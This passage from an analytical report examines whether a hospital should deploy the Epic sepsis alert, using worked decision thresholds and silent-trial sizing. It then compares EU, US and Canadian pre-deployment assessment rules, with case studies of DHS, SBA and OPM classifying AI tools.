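Studies without random assignment also link sepsis alerts to lower mortality, but they are weaker evidence. NIHR's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports 14% lower mortality among flagged patients in north-west London. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of an alert that called the rapid response team automatically. Epic itself cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its first version to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. An alert that selects patients poorly could still help a little by bringing staff to more bedsides, but extra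 ward rounds could do the same.

Evidence on outcomes is still scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies measured what happened to care or patients after an alert went into use. Wong's team did not design its study to measure the second version's effect on deaths.

The hospital should also consider other functions. The simplest is a score that staff can calculate from vital signs, such as NEWS, which the guidelines recommend for screening. EHRIntelligence's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness* describes a comparison in which Epic's first version was more accurate than simple scores at high thresholds, but was slower and missed more cases.

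Another option is to help doctors with patients they already suspect of having sepsis. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* evaluates a tool that places patients in four risk groups. A result in the highest group multiplies the odds of sepsis by 8.3, and one in the lowest multiplies them by 0.1. If 20% of suspected patients had sepsis (an invented figure), the odds before testing would be 0.25. A result in the highest group would raise the odds to about 2.1, a probability of 67%, and one in the lowest would reduce them to 0.025, a probability of 2.4%. Doctors could act on either result more confidently than on an alert that is right 12% of the time. But a tool used this way wouldn't find patients whom nobody suspects.

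### The decision, and the numbers that would reverse it

The hospital has to weigh the patients it could treat sooner against the alerts that help nobody. Suppose, using invented figures, that it would accept 50 unhelpful alerts to treat one patient sooner, and that it expects staff to respond in time to 60% of alerts. Then at least one alert in 51, or about 20 in every 1,000, has to lead to earlier treatment. Because staff respond in time to only 60%, about 33 in every 1,000 alerts have to concern patients who would otherwise be treated late.

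In the Michigan study, the first version's figure was 183 out of 6,971, or 26 per 1,000, so that version fails. Changing either invented number could reverse this result. The model would pass if staff responded to at least 75% of alerts, which a dedicated sepsis nurse might achieve, or if the hospital raised the ratio from 50 to about 63.

However, staff treated 867 of all 38,455 hospitalisations late, or 23 per 1,000. If the sepsis nurse responded to 90% of alerts, she would also pass this test by visiting patients chosen at random. The hospital therefore needs a second test, that the alert finds clearly more late-treated patients than random selection would. The first version fails this test, with 26 per 1,000 against 23, whatever the hospital assumes about costs or responses, so the right decision in 2021 would have been not to deploy it. If the model had flagged half of the 867 late-treated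 patients with the same number of alerts, the figure would have been 62 per 1,000 and the decision would have been different.

For the second version, neither Wong's nor Dutta's team reports how many of the flagged patients were treated late, so the most important number is missing. The hospital can measure it in a silent trial. The decision record might read:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Reject version 1; postpone version 2 until the silent trial is complete |
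| Gate 1 | At least 33 in 1,000 alerts come before treatment and concern patients whom staff treated late |
| Gate 2 | The lower confidence limit of that figure is above the rate among all patients |
| If it passes | Limited use on two wards, with alerts going to a sepsis nurse |
| Conditions | An alert prompts an examination, never antibiotics by itself; wards keep their own screening |
| Repeat the test if | Epic or the hospital retrains the model, or the definition of sepsis changes |

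The length of the trial depends on what the hospital wants to estimate. If the model catches about 60% of sepsis cases, estimating that share to within five percentage points takes (1.96/0.05)² × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 369 sepsis cases. Michigan had eight a day in 2019 and would have needed less than seven weeks. A hospital with two a day would need six months. The gates take longer to test because they concern a rarer event. Estimating a rate of 33 per 1,000 alerts to within 5 per 1,000 takes about 5,000 alerts, or seven and a half months at 22 a day. If the result is 40 per 1,000, the hospital can start limited use, but if it is 25, the hospital should drop the plan or try another function.

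### What a paper audit could have found

Before 2021, a hospital could have identified the model's main weaknesses by asking Epic how it defined sepsis, when it considered sepsis to have begun, whether antibiotics were among the inputs, and whether anyone outside the company had tested the model. Epic says its customers have "complete transparency" into the model, so the answers should have been available. They would have shown that the model had partly learned to recognise clinicians' own suspicions of sepsis, which was reason enough to require a test before launch.

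Without the model, the hospital could also have used its own records to count how many patients had sepsis, how many of them were treated late, and how many patients got a blood count in the first hour. If staff treated almost every sepsis patient in time, even an excellent alert could have helped few patients.

The only way to establish how well the model performs at a particular hospital is to run it there. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the first version. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes worse results at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital might have guessed from these factors that the model would perform badly there, but not how badly. Other buyers could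 have run the model silently first, as Dutta's team did with the second version for five and a half months before considering whether to use it.

Local testing is also the only way to set the threshold. To catch 60% of cases with the second version, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. Michigan would have missed more cases at Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would have had more false alarms at Michigan's.

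## What governments require before deployment, and how far it is done

The law requires some deployers to answer part of the four questions. The EU, the United States and Canada require certain organisations, mostly public bodies, to assess an AI system before using it. Whether the duty applies usually depends on the system's classification. Records from 2026 suggest that some US agencies classify tools too low, or finish the assessment long after staff have started using them.

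### How a use becomes high-risk in the EU

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. AI counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law already requires an outside body to assess. This includes many medical devices and probably the hospital's alarm tool. AI also counts as high-risk if its use is on a list covering eight areas, including hiring, education, public benefits and law enforcement.

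A provider can exempt a listed use by documenting that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. A benefits office's tool that sorts scanned letters by type might be exempt, but one that scores claimants on their personal histories would not be, because listed systems that profile people are always high-risk.

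The deployer usually inherits the provider's classification. But a deployer that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. A benefits office that let a general-purpose chatbot decide claims could therefore become responsible for documenting a model it didn't build.

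A safety-critical use can be missing from the list. The housing office's repair queue, for example, probably isn't on it, because the queue doesn't determine who is eligible for a service.

The duties for listed uses were to start in August 2026. Mills reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most of them. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

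### Provider duties and deployer duties

The Act gives the provider most of the work on data and design, and the deployer most of the work on use:

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data (Articles 10 and 26) | Makes the training, validation and test data relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | Makes sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
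| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Builds the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assigns overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Operation (Articles 13 and 26) | Supplies instructions for use | Follows them, monitors the system, keeps the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspends use if the system seems dangerous |
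| Effects on rights (Article 27) | No separate duty | Assesses them before first use, if it is one of the deployers covered |

Article 10 also requires the provider to state what it assumes the data measure. Stating this assumption would have exposed the problem with the algorithm that used the cost of care to represent patients' needs. But the provider's full technical file is for regulators, so a deployer that wants to read the assumptions should ask for them in the contract.

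Article 14 requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since doctors trained to use AI critically still did worse when it gave them wrong advice. Article 26 requires competent overseers but doesn't specify a joint test or any other proof of their competence.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

*Article 27* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess most listed uses before deployment. Companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must also assess those uses. Systems that are high-risk only under product law are exempt, so a public hospital might not have to assess its alarm tool. An ordinary private employer that screens applicants with AI is also exempt.

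The assessment has six parts. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It also sets out the specific risks to those groups, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. No part covers data quality, the error rate or a comparison with present practice, so a benefits office could complete the assessment without discovering that its current staff make fewer mistakes than the system.

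On 16 November 2026 the EU published a draft questionnaire for this assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questions follow the six parts and come with a draft notice on who must do the assessment and when. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The Commission plans an online version and was recruiting deployers to try the draft on their own systems. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, so the questions may still change.

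Two features meant to save work could weaken the assessment. The amended *Article 27* lets deployers refer to their data protection assessment or copy parts of it. This is reasonable where the two overlap, but an assessment of how an office handles personal data may contain nothing about wrongly stopped payments. A provision quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* also lets deployers rely, in similar cases, on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. A provider doesn't know how many cases each reviewer will have to check or what happens to a family whose payment stops, so the deployer has to supply those facts.

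Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), an expert note for EU-funded researchers, sets out a method that begins with planning, scoping and identifying risks. Deployers could use parts of this method while they wait for the template, though the note isn't official guidance.

### The "principal basis" test in the United States

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House's budget office (OMB) titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It doesn't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its rules on risk.

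Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to housing, credit, jobs or government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. An agency has to judge separately how much the output counts towards the decision and how much the decision matters.

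Fifteen categories of use are presumed to be high-impact, including assessing patients' risk, deciding who gets benefits, detecting fraud against government services, and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. But the list covers only AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision, so an official can avoid the presumption by deciding that the output is merely supportive.

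The memo doesn't define "principal basis", and its treatment of advisory tools is inconsistent. It states that risk can arise even if AI "merely informs" a decision or fails to act without alerting anyone, and that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Yet a footnote excludes AI in a high-impact field from the definition if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. A federal hospital could use that footnote to call a sepsis alert advisory, since a doctor decides on the treatment. But if staff stop looking for sepsis in patients without an alert, the tool's output determines who gets examined for it.

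### What high-impact status requires

Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect real use and complete an impact assessment. It must also train and assess the operators, provide human oversight, monitor the system, offer people a review or appeal where appropriate, and give users and the public a way to comment.

An agency that can't inspect the model may query the service and observe the outputs, or give test data to the vendor and get the results. Agencies should prefer to run the queries themselves, because a vendor that has the test data can prepare for it.

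The impact assessment has to summarise the data used to design, train, test and operate the system, explain how they were collected and prepared, and judge whether they suit the intended purpose. Where applicable, it must also describe what the data contain about legally protected groups. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the previous memo, from 2024, explicitly required agencies to assess differences in performance between demographic groups, and that the 2025 memo doesn't repeat this. An agency could now describe the groups in its data without reporting whether the tool works equally well for them.

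The assessment also has to compare the expected benefits with the agency's existing process, estimate the costs, and consider the effects of not using AI. Someone in the agency who wasn't involved in developing the system then reviews the assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk.

These requirements have two exceptions. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out where possible. The memo sets no maximum scale or duration. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a specific system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

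### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist or replace an official's judgement, so a department can't avoid it by calling a tool advisory. The department fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which has about a hundred questions, at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. It also has to publish the final results.

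Some questions measure risk and others measure what the department has done to reduce it. Under the scoring rules as they stood in 2025, the risk answers produce a raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation, it deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level:

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Final decision |
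|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or no impact, brief and reversible | The system may make it |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may make it |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person must make it |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person must make it |

The levels match this audit's idea of stakes more closely than the EU or US categories do, because they depend partly on whether the harm is reversible. From level II upwards, the department must also get a review from outside experts.

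Near the boundaries between levels, the deduction can perversely remove a safeguard. Suppose a system for deciding benefit claims has a raw score of 55%, which puts it at level III. If the department gives enough good answers about mitigation, the score falls to about 47% and the system drops to level II, where no person has to make the final decision, even though the harm to a wrongly refused claimant is the same. The department also answers the questions itself, so the score depends on how honestly it reports the risks and the mitigation.

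### The three sets of rules compared

The rules overlap most on decisions and oversight, and least on whether the system is any good at the work:

| Question | EU AI Act | M-25-21 | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | Regulated products and listed uses, with exemptions for minor tasks | Those for which the output is a principal basis | Administrative decisions that the system makes or assists |
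| What stakes? | Specific risks to affected groups | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | A scored impact level |
| Which data? | Mainly the provider's duty | A summary, with a judgement of fitness for purpose | Checks of quality and unintended bias |
| Whose expertise? | Competent overseers | Trained operators and an internal reviewer | Outside reviewers from level II |
| What is missing? | Comparison with present practice in the rights assessment | A definition of "principal basis" | A required measure of how well staff and system perform together |

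The Australian standard goes into more detail on data. But none of the rules in the table sets a maximum miss rate, and none requires the deployer to involve the people who do the work in choosing the AI's function. OMB comes closest to requiring a joint test of the AI and its operators, because agencies have to assess operators as well as train them. An agency could meet that requirement with a quiz at the end of a course, so a deployer that wants to know whether its staff catch errors will have to do more than the rule requires.

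### Tools that agencies call advisory

The "principal basis" test gives agencies an incentive to describe AI as support for a human decision. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security listed 51 uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The department justified most of those 46 determinations by saying that the tool only supported decisions.

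One of them, ELITE, uses generative AI to extract addresses for immigration officers from records such as warrants. The department says that officers review and validate these leads before deciding what to do. This review protects against outdated records only if officers check each address against an independent source, rather than just confirming that it matches the record ELITE used. An auditor would ask how many wrong addresses officers catch, but the department's public inventory has little information on how well its enforcement tools perform.

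A tool is less clearly advisory if people see only what the AI selects. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) discusses towers that scan the border and alert agents when they detect what is probably a person. DHS considers the system low-impact because it "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude, a research analyst at Democracy Forward, replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. She is right about the towers, because no agent reviews the places where the system raised no alert. But her broader claim, that nobody can review an AI output without being influenced by it, would make almost every tool high-impact.

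In January 2026 the Small Business Administration (SBA) signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Its managers told the inspector general that the use wasn't high-impact, although the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, as Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The memo lists fraud detection among the presumed high-impact uses, so the managers needed a documented reason to treat it otherwise, and the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses. In July, SBA (2026) announced that it was formalising and expanding the pilot, which also makes an exemption for pilots harder to claim.

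A fraud finding can cut borrowers off from the agency's loans. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency has suspended more than 150,000 borrowers in five states. ExecutiveGov doesn't attribute those suspensions to Palantir's software.

### When a human review counts

The most detailed official interpretation of the test is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memo issued on 27 August by OPM, the US government's personnel office. It says that AI that screens CVs, summarises candidates or even ranks them is typically not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence and justifies the result from the underlying record. The official should be able to reach the same result from the source documents alone.

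OPM also explains when a review doesn't count. If officials in practice just approve the AI's output, or if their written reasons merely restate the AI's, the agency has to treat the use as high-impact. The same applies if a score can't be traced to the hiring criteria and the applicant's own answers. These conditions are sensible, and employers outside government could adopt them.

It is hard to save much time with AI summaries without making them the main basis for decisions. If 400 people apply for a job and each application takes 12 minutes to read properly, reading them all takes 80 hours. If the official instead spends two minutes on each AI summary, the work takes about 13 hours, but the summary becomes the main basis for most of the decisions. AI can still save some time without replacing the official's own reading, by pointing to the relevant lines of a CV. An agency that expects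 to save most of the 80 hours should assume that its tool is high-impact.

The agency also has to decide whether officials review independently before it knows how they will behave. If it decides that they do, the memo's mandatory testing no longer applies, even though a test is the best way to find out. OPM partly closes this gap by calling for sampling and quality checks and telling agencies to revisit the classification if an audit finds that the review isn't working. An agency could do better by giving officials a few applications with wrong AI summaries before it classifies the tool.

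Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, told Alder (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026) that the guidance was generally a positive step because its instructions are clear. His main objection was that summaries and recommendations are likely to strongly influence who gets hired, even if an official makes the final decision.

### Assessments that came after the tool

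The memo gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document the required practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. In January, Homeland Security's immigration enforcement agency, ICE, was still working on the impact assessment for Mobile Fortify, an app that checks faces and fingerprints against government records. FedScoop reported that agents had been using it since May 2025. ICE had not yet identified the app's potential impacts or set up an appeal process. It was also using a tool that scored job applicants' CVs before finishing its tests of the tool.

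The Department of Homeland Security published an updated inventory in July, months after the deadline. It had generally filled in the sections on risk management for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The department may have completed the work before it updated the public record, so the delay doesn't prove that the safeguards were missing between April and July. It didn't respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

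ICE and the border agency, CBP, deleted information from other entries. ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted the fields on safeguards. CBP downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted its answers on risk management. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that when the department lowers its estimate of a system's risk, "the file gets thinner". A downgrade needs more evidence than the original classification did, because the agency has to explain what changed.

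The update also contained improvements. The department reclassified a transport security tool as high-impact and published information about its safeguards, though it considered an appeal process "not applicable". Its entry for a translation tool named the vendor and described the risks, but appeared a year after the tool was first used. The CV-scoring tool had been retired by July, about six months after its launch. The inventory gives no reason, so it isn't clear whether an assessment led to that decision.

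An auditor can check whether an assessment came too late by comparing the dates of the contract signing, the completed assessment and the first live use. EU and US rules both require an assessment before deployment but not before purchase, so a team can comply after it has lost most of its bargaining power. If the assessment came last, the auditor should look for anything it changed in the plan.

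### Complete forms with little evidence

An organisation can fill in every field and still provide little evidence that its systems work. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Homeland Security's January inventory contained the required information, but this finding didn't cover whether the systems worked. In the updated entry for Mobile Fortify, the answer on monitoring is that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", with no results or error rates. EconoTimes also reports that, according to the entry, ICE doesn't own, train, test or evaluate the models behind the app, which another part of the department operates.

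*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the public can't assess the risks of particular systems from such entries. This criticism is compatible with GAO's finding, since a form can be complete but uninformative. Security may justify withholding some details from the public, but the department's own auditors need to see the measurements. The problem is older than the current rules. In 2024 GAO found that the department hadn't ensured that the data behind one of its uses of AI in cybersecurity were reliable.

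Inventories can be incomplete as well. An earlier audit by the department's inspector general found that the department had left 66 AI uses out of its public list without a formal justification. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, although FedScoop reports that the agency had used AI since at least 2021. An auditor can compare the list with invoices, software licences and what staff say they use.

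Copied answers are another sign that an assessment is a formality. If it names the vendor's product but not the deployer's shifts, caseload or fallback, it probably came from the vendor. An auditor can replace the deployer's name with another organisation's and check whether any sentence becomes false. Whoever wrote the assessment should also be able to explain its answers without consulting it. For example, a benefits office that reports "accuracy of 95%" should know whose cases the vendor tested and which errors make up the other 5%.

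OPM supplies model wording for classifying a tool and for requesting a waiver. Agencies must add facts about their own workflow, so the wording can help an inexperienced team. But the wording becomes a formality if twenty tools have the same explanation.

### Nobody with the power to stop the project

An assessment can identify a serious fault and still change nothing. Under M-25-21, the internal reviewer sends comments to the person who accepts the risk but can't block the system. The chief AI officer can block it, in effect, by refusing a waiver or deciding that the use is high-impact. But the officer must also promote the adoption of AI across the agency, and if the officer's performance is judged partly by how many tools the agency adopts, that is a reason to approve a doubtful one.

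Homeland Security's new policy widens the chief AI officer's discretion by allowing the officer to waive any requirement in the department's directive, including its list of prohibited uses, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. This power can be useful in an emergency, but it also lets one official permit uses that the directive prohibits.

The Small Business Administration's AI governance board had never met. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses. Its deputy chief information officer wrote that the agency was working to set up the necessary structures, and managers said they had focused on computing infrastructure over the past year. This is a plausible explanation for the missing documents, but the agency still had the capacity to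 start and expand the Palantir project.

In the EU, a deployer has to notify the authority of its rights assessment but doesn't need approval to proceed. Canada requires approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, for systems at the top of its scale. A deployer without such a body can give someone outside the project the right to withhold the final payment or the login details.

### The cost of assessment and the cost of delay

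Defenders of lighter rules argue that caution also harms people. Starr, writing as the personnel office's chief information officer in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, says federal hiring takes 87 days on average, while applicants wait or take other jobs. He adds that an HR employee who introduces AI risks accusations of misuse, while others in the agency get the benefit of faster hiring. The employee's safest choice is therefore to do nothing, even if a tool would help.

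The argument about incentives is convincing, but the 87 days are weak evidence against assessments. The government's target is 80 days, and Starr doesn't estimate how much of the gap is due to AI rules or how much time AI would save. Part of the delay may come from security checks or from managers who take weeks to hold interviews. Both OPM and its critics also emphasise that high-impact status doesn't prohibit a tool.

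Figures for the cost of compliance are scarce. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight would cost a deployer about €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each high-risk system. At €30 an hour, €8,000 pays for about 267 hours. The benefits office in the earlier example needs one caseworker to review drafts for six hours a day, or about 1,320 hours over 220 working days, so €8,000 would cover only about a fifth of that time. The Commission's estimate was an average across very different systems and predates the rights assessment, so it can't be used as a budget for oversight or the assessment.

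The harm from delay depends on whether the tool works. The CONCERN warning system was associated with about one fewer death for every 295 patients. If that effect held in a hospital with 1,000 eligible patients a month, a three-month delay would lead to about ten more deaths. But the developers learned of the benefit through a randomised trial, and nobody could have known beforehand that waiting would do so much harm. Delaying the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model would have done almost no harm, because it found few late-treated patients whom random selection would have missed.

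Much of the delay is avoidable. A hospital can write its impact assessment during a silent trial, since the trial produces the figures that go into the assessment. An agency with thirty similar drafting tools can assess the shared parts once, and OMB encourages agencies to streamline approval of closely related uses.
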